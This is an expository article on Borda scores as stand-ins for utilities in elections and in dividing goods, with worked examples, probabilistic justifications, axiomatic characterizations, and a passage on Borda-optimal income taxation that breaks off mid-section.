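# Borda scores as linear utilities in voting and fair division

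## Rankings, points and three meanings of "linear"

A Borda score is a number that stands for a place in a ranking. Each place earns one point more than the place below it. In a three-candidate election, for example, a voter's favorite scores 2, the middle candidate 1 and the last candidate 0. The scores are named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French mathematician and naval officer who proposed electing the candidate with the most points. Nicholas of Cusa had described a similar method in 1435.

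Voting is the older use of the points. Economists and computer scientists now also use them as stand-ins for utilities when they know how people rank things but not how strongly they care. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a person, so researchers can use the points to compare how well off people are under two voting rules or two ways of sharing out items. How far to trust the comparison depends on several assumptions, which are easy to confuse partly because researchers use the word "linear" for three different ones.

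### An election with five voters

A ranking is one person's order of the alternatives, with no ties, and a profile is the list of everyone's rankings. The number of people is n and the number of alternatives is m. In one profile with n = 5 and m = 3, three people rank a first, b second and c last (abc for short), and two rank them bca.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from each of the three abc voters | 2 | 1 | 0 |
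| Points from each of the two bca voters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

So b wins by a point, even though a majority of the voters put a first.

A Borda total is also a count of head-to-head votes. A voter who puts an alternative in place k prefers it to the m − k alternatives below it, and m − k is the score it receives. Here a gets three votes against b and three against c, for a total of 6. Alternative b gets two votes against a and all five against c, for a total of 7, and c gets 2, both against a. An alternative that beats each of the others head to head is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and rival. In this election that is a, which wins both its contests 3–2. Condorcet counted contests won, whereas Borda counted votes across all the contests, so b's 5–0 win over c gives it a higher total than a despite its one-vote loss to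 a.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has a larger case of the same kind, with 21 voters and four candidates. The candidates' totals are 24, 44, 38 and 20, whether we add up their head-to-head votes or their points by place. The Condorcet winner is the candidate with 38, and theorists still disagree about whether that candidate or the one with 44 ought to win such an election.

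The total also determines an alternative's average place, because it equals n × (m − average place). The alternative with the most points therefore always has the best average place. In the five-voter election, the average places are 1.8 for a, 1.6 for b and 2.6 for c, so b's total is 5 × (3 − 1.6) = 7 points. This relationship holds because an alternative loses the same number of points with each step down a ranking.

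### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking carries only ordinal information, which shows that a voter prefers a to b but not by how much. Cardinal information also includes the relative sizes of the gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes the two by how we can change a person's numbers without losing information. If the information is ordinal, we can make any change that keeps the order, so 2, 1, 0 and 100, 1, 0 are equivalent. If it is cardinal, we can only add a constant to all the numbers or multiply them all by a positive constant, which preserves the ratio between any two gaps.

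Knowing the gaps between options on each voter's own scale is not enough to tell whether one voter's gap between a and b is bigger than another's. Adding utilities across people requires a common unit, while finding the worst-off person requires a way to compare levels. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded much of modern social choice theory, assumed that comparing either gaps or levels between people is meaningless. That may be reasonable for elections, where it is often hard to learn more from voters than their rankings.

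Using Borda scores as utilities assumes that every voter assigns the same utility to the same place, and so has the same gaps between places. In the five-voter election, the size of those gaps affects whether a or b has the higher total utility. Suppose the top place is worth 2 points, the bottom place 0, and the middle place x to every voter. Then a's total is 6 and b's is 4 + 3x, so b is ahead only if x is more than 2/3. Borda's rule sets x at 1, which puts b ahead. But the rankings fit any x between 0 and 2, and if voters care about little except getting their favorite, a has the higher total utility.

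In *Positional Scoring-Based Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, Baumeister, Bouveret and colleagues (2017) do not claim that positional scores match people's actual utilities or even come close, though they think researchers could perhaps learn suitable scores from experimental data in particular domains. They accept this gap in exchange for asking people only for rankings. Equal steps between ranks may still be a sensible guess for someone who knows only the ranking, but justifying that guess takes an argument beyond the ranking itself.

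### Dividing three goods

The same points can value goods that people are going to own. Suppose two people must divide three goods that nobody can split or share. One ranks them abc and the other bca. The goods a person receives are that person's bundle. In this setting the usual Borda scores are 3, 2 and 1, and the value of a bundle is the sum of the scores of its goods. Baumeister and colleagues use this case as their first example. If the first person gets {a} and the second gets {b, c}, their bundles are worth 3 and 3 + 2 = 5.

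Last place scored 0 in the election and scores 1 here. Papers on voting mostly run the points from m − 1 down to 0. Procaccia's lecture slides *Voting Rules* (2025), for example, give m − k points to the alternative in place k. Some voting texts start at 1 instead, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, and so did Borda himself. Papers on division mostly run the points from m down to 1, so that place k earns m − k + 1, because, as Baumeister and colleagues explain, a score of 1 for the bottom item means that getting it is better than getting nothing. In an election, an extra point per place adds the same n points to every alternative. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the five-voter totals become 11, 12 and 7, and b still wins by one. In division, each item in a bundle earns the extra point, so the choice can matter when bundles differ in size.

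Once each person's bundle has a value, those values can be used to judge the whole division. Three measures are commonly used. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities. Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off person. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the utilities. The table applies these measures to the three best ways of dividing the goods.

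| First person / second person | Utilities | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} / {b, c} | 3 and 5 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| {a, c} / {b} | 4 and 3 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| {a, b} / {c} | 5 and 2 | 7 | 2 | 10 |

The split {a} / {b, c} has the highest sum and product, and it ties with {a, c} / {b} on the minimum. Leximin, a common refinement of the egalitarian measure, breaks such ties by comparing the scores of the second-worst-off person, then the third if necessary, and so on. Under leximin, {a} / {b, c} wins because its second-worst-off person gets 5 rather than 4.

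The measures require different kinds of comparison between people. The sum needs a common unit, because multiplying one person's scores by ten would make that person's wishes dominate the total. The minimum needs comparable levels. The product needs a meaningful zero but not a common unit, since multiplying one person's scores by ten multiplies every division's product by ten and leaves the order of the divisions unchanged. Everyone has the same set of Borda scores to assign, so all three measures are easy to calculate, and it is easy to forget that the comparisons behind them are assumptions.

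### Other ways to score a ranking

Borda's points are one of many ways to score a ranking. A score function g(k) gives the number of points for the candidate or item a person ranks in place k. Normally everyone has the same g, and the points never rise down the ranking. Plurality voting, where each voter names a single candidate, gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other place. It is the simplest case of k-approval, which gives 1 point for each of the top k places and 0 for the rest. Lexicographic scores fall so steeply that each item outweighs all the lower-ranked ones together. Quasi-indifferent scores are nearly the same for every place, which suits settings where everyone should get about the same number of items.

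With four items, the functions look like this:

| Score function | Points for places 1 to 4 | Steps down |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Lexicographic | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Quasi-indifferent | 1.04, 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| A concave example | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |

A convex score function has its larger steps near the top of the ranking, as the lexicographic one does. It describes people who care a lot about getting a favorite and much less about the order of the rest. A concave function has its larger steps near the bottom and describes people who mainly want to avoid the worst. Borda scores, whose steps are all equal, are on the boundary between the two. The 2-approval scores are neither convex nor concave, since their only step is in the middle.

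### Three senses of "linear"

In *A Social Welfare Optimal Sequential Allocation Procedure*, Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh (2013) study people who take turns picking items. All three senses of "linear" appear in the paper, but only one concerns the shape of the score function.

**Equal steps.** A score function is linear if g(k) = αk + β for some constants α and β, with α negative so that lower places are worth less. Each step down the ranking then lowers the score by the same amount. Borda scores have α = −1, with β = m + 1 in division and β = m in voting. The quasi-indifferent scores in the table above are also linear. A person can care very little about which item they get and still have linear scores, because the gaps between consecutive scores must be equal but can be any size.

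**Adding up over a bundle.** Utility is additive if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. This assumption is about how items combine, so it is compatible with any score function. Suppose someone ranks four items in the order abcd. Borda scores make the bundles {a, d} and {b, c} equal, at 5 each. Lexicographic scores put {a, d} ahead by 9 to 6, and the concave scores in the table put {b, c} ahead by 8 to 6. All three calculations are additive, but they disagree because the steps between consecutive scores differ.

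Scores can also have equal steps without being additive. If the goods in the three-item example were apartments and each person could live in only one, the second person might still score them 3, 2 and 1. That person would then value {b, c} at 3, the score of the better apartment, instead of 5.

Additivity rules out this sort of substitution between items. It also rules out items that are worth more together, such as a plane ticket to Paris and a hotel room there for the same night. Researchers accept the restriction largely because ranking every possible bundle would be too demanding. With 16 items, there are 65,536 bundles. The restriction doesn't matter in an election with a single winner, because there is only one thing to value. But anyone who uses Borda utilities to divide several items assumes both equal steps and additivity.

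**Averaging over lotteries.** A lottery here is any process that picks an outcome by chance, such as a coin toss that decides who gets an item. Utility is linear in this sense if the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An abc voter with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 would then be indifferent between having b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. This is a claim about the voter's attitude to risk, and a ranking gives no evidence for or against it.

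This kind of linearity also lies behind one of the best-known arguments for adding people's utilities, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 2006) includes it in its survey. Suppose that for each person, and for society, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but a plain sum of Borda scores does, by giving everyone the same scale and weight.

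Linearity of expectation is related to this assumption but is purely mathematical. It states that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the quantities depend on one another, and it assumes nothing about how people feel about risk. Kalinowski and colleagues use it to write expected utilitarian welfare as the sum of each person's expected utility. The profile is random in their model. They assume full independence, which voting theorists call impartial culture, so each person's ranking is drawn independently and all m! possible rankings are equally likely.

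If one person takes their favorite of three items and the other gets the remaining two, the first person gets 3 points. Whichever item is taken, each remaining item is equally likely to be in any place in the second person's ranking, so it is worth (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2 points on average. The two remaining items are therefore worth 4 points together on average, even though their scores are not independent, and expected utilitarian welfare is 3 + 4 = 7. In the abc and bca case, the same procedure gives 8 because the first person takes a, which the second person ranks last.

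Egalitarian and Nash welfare do not split up this way. If two people toss a coin for a single item worth 1 point to each of them, each expects half a point, and the expected sum is 1. But one of them always gets nothing, so the expected minimum is 0, while the minimum of their expected utilities is a half. The expected product is also 0, while the product of their expected utilities is a quarter.

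## Equal steps as a guess at unknown utilities

The rankings in the five-voter election do not show how highly the abc voters value b, their middle candidate, so we cannot tell from them whether a or b has the higher total utility. But someone who has to choose a candidate can still estimate the average utility of a second-place candidate. The main defense of Borda scores is that if every level of utility in some range is equally likely, expected utility falls by the same amount with each step down the ranking.

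### Borda's argument and Laplace's

In *On elections by ballot*, a memoir he first presented to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, Borda considered a voter who ranks A first, B second and C third. The "merit" this voter sees in B could lie anywhere between that of A and that of C, and "one has no reason to say" that the voter placed B nearer to A than to C. Borda concluded that the steps from C to B and from B to A must count the same. If last place represents a merit of a, second place represents a + b and first place a + 2b. Since the values of a and b do not affect the winner, he set both to 1. He then argued that, because all voters are equal, a given place must count the same on every ballot.

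His example has 21 voters. One ranks the candidates ABC, seven rank them ACB, seven BCA and six CBA. A has 8 first places, B has 7 and C has 6. The points reverse that order, with 47 for C, 42 for B and 37 for A.

Borda counts B as exactly halfway between A and C because there is no reason to think B is nearer to either. That inference is quick, and it is more convincing as a claim about averages. If B is equally likely to be anywhere between A and C, B's expected merit is halfway between theirs. Borda said the same reasoning covers four candidates, and on this reading it does. The second candidate's expected merit is midway between the first's and the third's, and the third's is midway between the second's and the fourth's. Only equally spaced values satisfy both conditions.

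The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supposed that a voter's opinion of each candidate's merit is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some upper limit, the same for all candidates. The average merits of the ranked candidates are then in the proportion 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting from last place. The Spanish survey *Justificaciones de la regla de Borda* (2007) dates this argument to 1795, the year Laplace lectured on probability at the École normale. He returned to the subject in *Concerning the Selections and the Decisions of Assemblies*, a chapter of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, where he worried that voters' private interests would distort the rankings, for example by leading them to put their favorite's strongest rivals last.

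Condorcet doubted that the points had to fall in equal steps. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, quotes Condorcet's description of Borda's method, in which second place gets less than first place, third place gets less than second, and the "law of decreases" remains to be set. The theorems below determine that law from an assumption about how utilities vary.

### Why sorted uniform draws are equally spaced

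Suppose a voter's utilities for m alternatives are drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. The voter ranks the alternatives by utility, and we see only the ranking. What is the expected utility of the alternative in place k?

Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, give a short proof that m independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 are equally spaced in expectation. If m + 1 points are placed at random on a circle of circumference 1, they divide it into m + 1 arcs. By symmetry, the arcs all have the same expected length, which is 1/(m + 1) because the lengths add up to 1. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives a line from 0 to 1. The other m points are then m independent uniform draws, and the arcs are the gaps between them, including the gaps below the lowest draw and above the highest.

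The alternative in place k has k gaps above it, so its expected utility is

1 − k/(m + 1) = (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1).

With three alternatives, the expected utilities are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For m alternatives, multiplying the expected utilities by m + 1 gives m + 1 − k, the Borda scores used in item division, which run from m down to 1. Subtracting 1 from each gives the voting version, m − k.

In an election, any uniform interval leads to the same winner, as long as it is the same for every voter, but in division the choice of interval matters. If item values are uniform between 0 and 1, three items have expected values in the ratio 3:2:1. If they are uniform between 1 and 2, the expected values are 1.75, 1.5 and 1.25, a ratio of 7:6:5. The steps are still equal, but the number of items a person gets now matters much more than which items they are.

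An expected value is a poor guide to any single voter's utilities. If a voter's utilities for three options are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the middle one has a standard deviation of about 0.22, nearly as large as the 0.25 step between the expected utilities of adjacent places. The scores are right on average, but in a small election the errors may not cancel.

### The general theorem

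Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, assumed that every voter's utility for every alternative is drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be any distribution with a density and a finite average, not just the uniform one. They also assumed that utilities are comparable between voters. They then looked for the rule that, for every profile, picks the alternative with the highest expected utilitarian welfare given the rankings.

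The best rule is always a scoring rule, for any number of voters and alternatives, even though the search covered every rule that uses only rankings. The proof has three steps. By linearity of expectation, an alternative's expected total is the sum of its expected utilities to each voter. Because voters' utilities are independent, one voter's ranking gives no information about another's utilities. And because a voter's utilities for the different alternatives all come from the same distribution, only an alternative's place on the ballot matters, not which alternative it is. Write e(k) for the expected utility of whatever a voter ranks in place k. The best rule then gives e(k) points for each place k, and we can rescale the points to run from 1 to 0:

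g(k) = (e(k) − e(m)) / (e(1) − e(m)).

The quantities e(k) are known in statistics as expected order statistics, the average values of the largest draw, the second largest and so on.

The density, the curve that shows how common each level of utility is, determines the shape of the scores. If it rises, high utilities are common and low ones rare, so a voter's best few alternatives tend to have similar utilities and the worst ones are spread out. The scores are therefore concave, with larger steps near the bottom, and confusing first place with second loses less utility than confusing second-last with last. If the density falls, most alternatives are mediocre and a few stand out, so the scores are convex, with larger steps near the top. A uniform density gives equal steps, which are the Borda scores.

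Other densities give mixed shapes. If most utilities are close to the middle, as in a bell curve, the larger steps are at both ends of the ranking. If voters either love or hate most alternatives, the larger steps are in the middle, between the alternatives they love and those they hate.

### The five-voter election again

With three candidates, a scoring rule depends on a single number, w, the weight of second place when first place is worth 1 and last place 0. From the three abc voters and two bca voters, a gets 3 points and b gets 2 + 3w, so b wins if w is more than 1/3.

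Uniform utilities give w = 1/2, so b is the better choice. In the original units, b's expected total is 3 × 1/2 + 2 × 3/4 = 3, and a's is 3 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 2.75. But even if the five voters' utilities are uniform, b has the higher actual total in only about 70% of the cases that fit these rankings.

An exponential density, a standard model of waiting times, falls steadily from its highest point at zero and has a long tail of rare, large values. If three light bulbs have exponential lifetimes that average one year, the expected wait for the first failure is 1/3 of a year. The second failure takes another 1/2 year on average, and the last bulb burns for one more year on average. The expected order statistics are therefore 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. Rescaling them gives weights of 1, 1/3 and 0, and a and b tie exactly.

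| Distribution of utilities | w | Score of a | Score of b | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising density (2u for u from 0 to 1) | 4/7 | 3 | 3.71 | b |
| Uniform | 1/2 | 3 | 3.5 | b |
| Falling density (2 − 2u for u from 0 to 1) | 3/7 | 3 | 3.29 | b |
| Exponential | 1/3 | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Square of an exponential draw | 5/27 | 3 | 2.56 | a |

For a to be the better choice, the utilities have to be more top-heavy than exponential ones, so a falling density alone is not enough. A voter's favorite is then typically far ahead of the rest.

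In some elections the distribution of utilities makes no difference. Barnett reproduces Condorcet's example of 81 voters, in which A beats each rival head to head, including B by 41 to 40. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, and B has 39 first places and 31 second places. If a first place scores 1, a second w and a third 0, B's score exceeds A's by 8 − 8w, which is positive for any w below 1. So if all utilities are independent draws from one distribution, B is the better guess whatever the distribution is, although a majority prefers A.

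### Guessing the lowest and highest utility

Apesteguia and colleagues asked the same question about maximin and maximax welfare. Maximin, also called the egalitarian measure, judges an alternative by the utility of its worst-off voter, and maximax by the utility of its best-off voter. Under either measure, expected welfare is no longer the sum of the voters' expected utilities, and the exact maximin rule is not generally a scoring rule.

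To simplify, they replaced the distribution of utility at each place k with an exponential distribution that has the same average, e(k). The maximin rule then becomes a scoring rule whose weights are the utilitarian ones, each multiplied by e(1)/e(k). This raises the scores of the middle places, making the rule more like negative voting, in which each voter names only a least-liked alternative. For maximax the factor is (u − e(1))/(u − e(k)), where u is the highest possible utility. This lowers the middle scores and brings the rule closer to plurality.

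With three candidates and uniform utilities, w rises from 1/2 to 3/4 under maximin and falls to 1/4 under maximax. In the five-voter election, maximin therefore favors b, by 4.25 to 3, and maximax favors a, by 3 to 2.75. These scores are approximate, but exact calculation gives the same winners. The worst-off voter's expected utility is about 0.29 if b wins and 0.14 if a wins, while the best-off voter's is about 0.88 if b wins and 0.90 if a wins. Someone who accepts uniform utilities can still reject Borda's rule because they care about something other than total utility.

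Even when the goal is total utility, the best rule depends on how success is measured. *On the Justice of Voting Systems*, an earlier working paper by Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2006), scores each rule by how often it picks the alternative with the highest total. With two voters, three alternatives and uniform utilities, Borda does so 73.9% of the time. Rules with w between 0 and 1/2 do slightly better, at a little over 74%. Much of the difference comes from profiles where the two voters have opposite rankings, abc and cba. All three alternatives then have the same expected total, so Borda's three-way tie does not lower expected welfare. But b, which has middling utility for both voters, has the highest total only 30% of the time, against 35% each for a and c. A rule with a lower w never picks b in such profiles, so it finds the best alternative more often, but its average welfare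 is no higher.

### How much symmetry the result needs

The assumption that a voter's utilities for different alternatives are independent is stronger than necessary. Boutilier and colleagues assumed only that each voter's utilities are drawn together, independently of other voters' utilities, from a common distribution that stays the same when the alternatives are renamed. Among all rules that use only rankings, the one with the highest expected utilitarian welfare is again a scoring rule, and the score for each place is the expected utility of the alternative a voter ranks there.

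Their proof instead uses a theorem by the economist Peyton Young that characterizes scoring rules by a few properties. One is consistency, which means that if two separate electorates would choose the same alternative, the combined electorate must choose it too. Maximizing expected welfare has this property because an alternative's expected total in the combined electorate is the sum of its totals in the two parts. Another property is continuity, which means that if one electorate has a clear winner, enough copies of that electorate will outweigh any other group of voters. Maximizing expected welfare has this property too, because the winner's lead in expected welfare grows with every copy.

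The weaker assumption covers cases that the independence assumption excludes. Suppose every voter divides one unit of utility among three candidates, and every division is equally likely. A high utility for one candidate leaves less for the others, so the three utilities are not independent. The expected shares for first, second and third place are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. These rescale to 1, 1/3 and 0, the same weights as for exponential utilities, so a and b tie again.

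This example is a problem for the idea that Borda scores follow from ignorance alone. Treating all utilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely and treating all divisions of one unit as equally likely both seem to assume nothing, but they lead to different scores. A third version supports Borda, because if we rescale each voter's utilities so that the favorite is worth 1 and the last choice 0, and treat the others as uniform in between, the expected values are equally spaced. Borda's own argument for three candidates is closest to this third version.

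Symmetry between alternatives also implies full independence (impartial culture), which Boutilier and colleagues call unrealistic. In most real elections, people know something about the candidates beforehand. If everyone knows that one candidate is divisive, for example, ranking that candidate second may mean something different from ranking someone else second, and points that depend only on place will not reflect the difference.

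### Large electorates

The economist Robert Weber had reached a version of the result decades earlier. In unpublished work from the late 1970s, he assumed uniform utilities and compared voting systems in very large electorates. According to passages that endolith transcribed in *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*, he defined a system's effectiveness as its gain in expected total utility over picking a candidate at random, divided by the gain from always electing the best candidate.

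| Candidates | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.65% | 81.65% |
| 3 | 75.00% | 86.60% |
| 5 | 64.55% | 91.29% |
| 10 | 49.79% | 95.35% |
| Limit as the number grows | 0% | 100% |

With two candidates, every system reduces to majority rule, which can't register how strongly people feel. With m candidates, Borda's effectiveness is √(m/(m + 1)). The fraction under the root is the average share of the variation among a voter's utilities that equally spaced scores capture. This share is three quarters with three candidates and ten elevenths with ten. *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (Weber, 1978) therefore finds that Borda is essentially as effective as any system can be when there are many candidates.

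With three candidates, one system that lets each voter vote either for or against a single candidate does better than Borda, reaching an effectiveness of 87.5%. The voter's choice shows whether their middle candidate is closer to the top or to the bottom, which a ranking cannot show. Boutilier and colleagues proved that, among rules that use only rankings, Borda is exactly optimal for uniform utilities with any number of voters. Weber's result compared only scoring rules and some close relatives, and only in the limit of many voters.

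Large electorates also allow weaker assumptions about the rankings. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) allows any profile, including those where some candidates are much more popular than others. Each voter's utilities are independent draws from one common distribution, sorted to match the voter's ranking. To allow for uncertainty about how to compare voters, Pivato multiplied each person's utilities by an unknown random factor with an average of 1. As the electorate grows, the scoring rule built from the distribution's expected order statistics comes within any chosen margin of the highest possible average utility, with a probability that approaches 1. If extreme utilities are rare enough, halving the margin at a given confidence level takes at most about four times as many voters.

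The result holds because individual errors average out, which happens only if they are unrelated to the rankings. Voters with one ranking must not care systematically more than voters with another. The five-voter election is too small for Pivato's theorem to apply, but it illustrates the problem. With uniform utilities, the three abc voters expect to lose 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 in total if b wins instead of a, and the two bca voters expect to gain 2 × 1/2 = 1. If the bca voters' stakes were less than three quarters as large as the abc voters', a would be the better choice, even in a larger electorate with the same proportions.

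Pivato's theorem supports Borda's rule for many distributions of utility when there are exactly three alternatives. If utilities are drawn from a distribution that is symmetric around its center, the middle draw is on average at the center, and the top and bottom draws are on average equally far from it. The best score for the middle alternative is therefore halfway between the other two, whether the distribution is a bell curve, uniform, or polarized with peaks at both ends. With four or more alternatives, symmetry does not guarantee equal steps. For seven alternatives and normally distributed utilities, the best scores on a scale from 0 to 6 are about 6, 4.68, 3.78, 3, 2.22, 1.32 and 0. The steps are about 1.32 at the ends and 0.78 in the middle, while Borda's are all 1. Pivato concludes that researchers have to find the right distribution empirically.

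Some electorates don't fit any single distribution. One voter may like most of the alternatives while another likes only one in ten. For such electorates, Pivato proved a similar result for approval voting, in which each voter names every alternative they consider good enough.

He also found conditions under which majority rule identifies the best alternative. For any two alternatives, each voter has a difference in utility between them. If the average and the median of these differences have the same sign for every pair of alternatives, then a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest total utility. The five-voter election fails this test if the voters' utilities are their Borda scores. The differences in favor of b are −1, −1, −1, 2 and 2, so the median is −1 while the average is 0.2. In a large electorate, the condition is very likely to hold if, for example, voters' utilities come from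 a joint normal distribution with a different average for each alternative.

### When the aim is to find an able candidate

Equal steps are almost never best in the model of *Voting in Hiring Committees* (Baharad and Danziger 2018), where the aim is instead to select a high-ability candidate. A committee of three chooses among three job candidates, each of whom has either high or low ability, and the best rule is the one most likely to select a candidate with high ability. The members have the same tastes, but each receives an imperfect signal about every candidate and ranks the candidates accordingly, breaking ties at random.

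Baharad and Danziger found that, with three voters and three candidates, the values of w fall into seven cases. Four are single points: plurality (w = 0), Borda (w = 1/2), a rule with w = 2/3 and inverse plurality (w = 1). The other three are the ranges between these points, and all values of w within a range always produce the same outcomes. Only rules within the ranges can be uniquely best, because the four single points produce more ties, which a lottery then breaks.

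Suppose two members rank the candidates abc and the third ranks them bca. Borda gives a and b 4 points each and picks between them by lot. A second-place score w just below 1/2 selects a, and one just above 1/2 selects b. In the utility model with uniform draws, choosing by lot loses nothing, since a and b have the same expected total. In the hiring model, one of them is usually more likely to have high ability. If each candidate has a 50% chance of high ability and members read high and low ability correctly 80% of the time, a has about a 71% chance of high ability and b about 67%. If members instead recognize high ability 90% of the time but low ability only 60% of the time, the chances are about 60% for a and 70% for b. Borda's rule chooses by lot in both cases. It can match the best rule only when the chances for a and b are equal, so Baharad and Danziger call it "hardly ever optimal".

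The best w depends on the kind of mistakes members make. If they are good at recognizing low ability, an able candidate seldom ends up second behind a weak one, so second place should count for little. If they are good at recognizing high ability but often overrate weak candidates, second place should count for more.

In the utility model, a voter who ranks b first is better off if b wins, whatever other voters think. In the hiring model, each ranking is evidence about a fact that is the same for everyone, and success is yes-or-no rather than a total utility. Borda's word "merit" fits either reading, which may be why people have used his argument for both. Baharad and Danziger expect their conclusions to hold for more candidates, committee members and levels of ability, although the advantage over the standard rules shrinks as candidates and members are added.

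## Borda totals as a welfare standard in their own right

Borda scores are the right estimates of average utility if utilities are uniformly distributed, but not if they are, say, exponentially distributed. Some theorists avoid this problem by defending the scores without making any claim about people's hidden utilities. They start from conditions that a fair way of combining people's judgments should meet, and prove that only Borda's method meets them.

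### Counting the differences people can perceive

In 1952 the statistician Leo Goodman and the economist Harry Markowitz started from the fact that people can tell only so many levels of satisfaction apart. Someone sweetening coffee doesn't notice one extra grain of sugar but does notice a spoonful. Numbering the levels each person can distinguish, from the worst upward, gives every option a whole number for each person. Society must then rank the options using these numbers.

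In their survey, Chebotarev and Shamis list three conditions from Goodman and Markowitz's theorem:

- An option ranks higher if it puts someone at a higher level and nobody at a lower one.
- Exchanging two people's numbers makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to all of one person's numbers makes no difference, so only the gaps between a person's levels matter.

Together, these conditions imply that society ranks options by the sum of the levels. Suppose option x puts two people at levels 5 and 2, and option y puts them at 4 and 3. By the third condition, we can subtract 4 from the first person's levels and 2 from the second's, which leaves 1 and 0 for x, and 0 and 1 for y. The two options then differ only in who gets which level, so they tie. One person's gain of a level therefore always offsets another's loss of one. If every combination of levels is possible, a series of such trades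 connects any two options with the same total, so they tie, and the first condition ranks an option with a higher total above one with a lower total.

This argument leads to Borda totals only if adjacent places in a ranking are always one perceptible step apart. A person who ranks a just above b may perceive one step between them or ten, and the ranking doesn't show which, so measuring the steps requires other data. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, argue that people's real choices reveal their just-noticeable differences, which make it meaningful to compare one person's utility gains with another's.

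The second and third conditions are also open to dispute, because they give more weight to people who draw finer distinctions. A wine critic who ranks one bottle ten perceptible steps above another would outweigh nine guests who each rank it one step below.

### Young's four axioms

Peyton Young's 1974 theorem, which requires only rankings, shows that Borda's rule is the only way of choosing winners that satisfies four axioms. *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking* (Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé, 2026) names them as neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation.

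| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | The names of the alternatives make no difference | A bonus for the status quo |
| Faithfulness | If there is only one voter, that voter's favorite wins | Calling every election a tie, or electing the lowest Borda total |
| Consistency | If two groups have any winners in common, exactly those win when the groups vote together | Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner |
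| Cancellation | If every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the alternatives tie | Plurality and other scoring rules with unequal steps |

Consistency conflicts with Condorcet's approach. In the five-voter election, where three people rank abc and two rank bca, the Condorcet winner is a. Suppose six new voters join, two each with the rankings acb, cba and bac. The three alternatives are in symmetrical positions among these six, so a rule that treats voters and alternatives equally must produce a three-way tie. The only winner the two groups share is then a, so consistency requires a to win when all eleven vote together. But among the eleven, b beats a by 6–5 and c by 7–4, so b is the Condorcet winner. Borda's rule picks b among the five, produces a tie among the six and picks b among the eleven, as consistency requires.

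Few rules other than scoring rules are consistent and treat all voters equally and all alternatives equally. Cancellation then determines the spacing between the scores. Suppose one voter ranks abc and another cba. Each head-to-head contest ends 1–1, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. If first place scores 1, second w and third 0, then a and c get 1 point each and b gets 2w, so w must be 1/2.

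That small election also provides the best objection to Young. Electing b gives both voters their middle option, while electing a or c gives one voter the best option and the other the worst. Anyone who wants to protect the worst-off voter will prefer b to a tie, and so will reject cancellation.

Kelly and Qi (2018), in *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*, derive equal steps between adjacent places without combining electorates. Their condition, balancedness, requires the winners to stay the same when one voter ranks x immediately above y, another ranks y immediately above x, and both swap the two. Under a scoring rule, x loses one step on the first ballot and gains one on the second, perhaps much lower down. These changes always offset each other only if all the steps are equal, and Kelly and Qi show that Borda is the only scoring rule that meets the condition.

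Young's axioms concern which alternatives win, not well-being, and they still hold if we double every score or add ten points to it. They therefore justify a rule for choosing, but give no reason to think that a total of 7 represents more well-being than a total of 6. The totals also have an interpretation unrelated to welfare. As Suzuki and colleagues explain, Farkas and Nitzan proved in 1979 that a Borda winner is an alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighboring alternatives to reach the top of every ballot. In the five-voter election, b needs 3 swaps, a needs 4 and c needs 8, which in each case is the maximum total of 10 minus the alternative's own total.

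According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen thought that relying on rankings alone was easier to justify in voting than in evaluating welfare. Someone judging a policy may know much more about how it affects people than how they rank the options.

### Borda-optimal income taxes

Ivanov (2022), in *Borda-optimal taxation of labour income* (*Social Choice and Welfare*), looked for the income tax schedule with the highest Borda total in the United States. He wanted a standard that reflects the democratic idea of combining people's preferences and does not depend on how strongly anyone feels. Majority rule also fits that description, but with many possible schedules, there may be none that beats all the others head to head.

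In Ivanov's model, people differ in how much they can earn per unit of work. They like consumption, dislike work and rank tax schedules only by the effect on themselves. A higher tax rate on extra income makes them work less, by an amount that depends on the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage by which their work increases if their take-home wage rises by 1%. Because economists disagree about this number, Ivanov tried 0.25, 0.5 and 1. He inferred people's earning power from American incomes in 2014 and required every schedule to raise $11,735 per adult.

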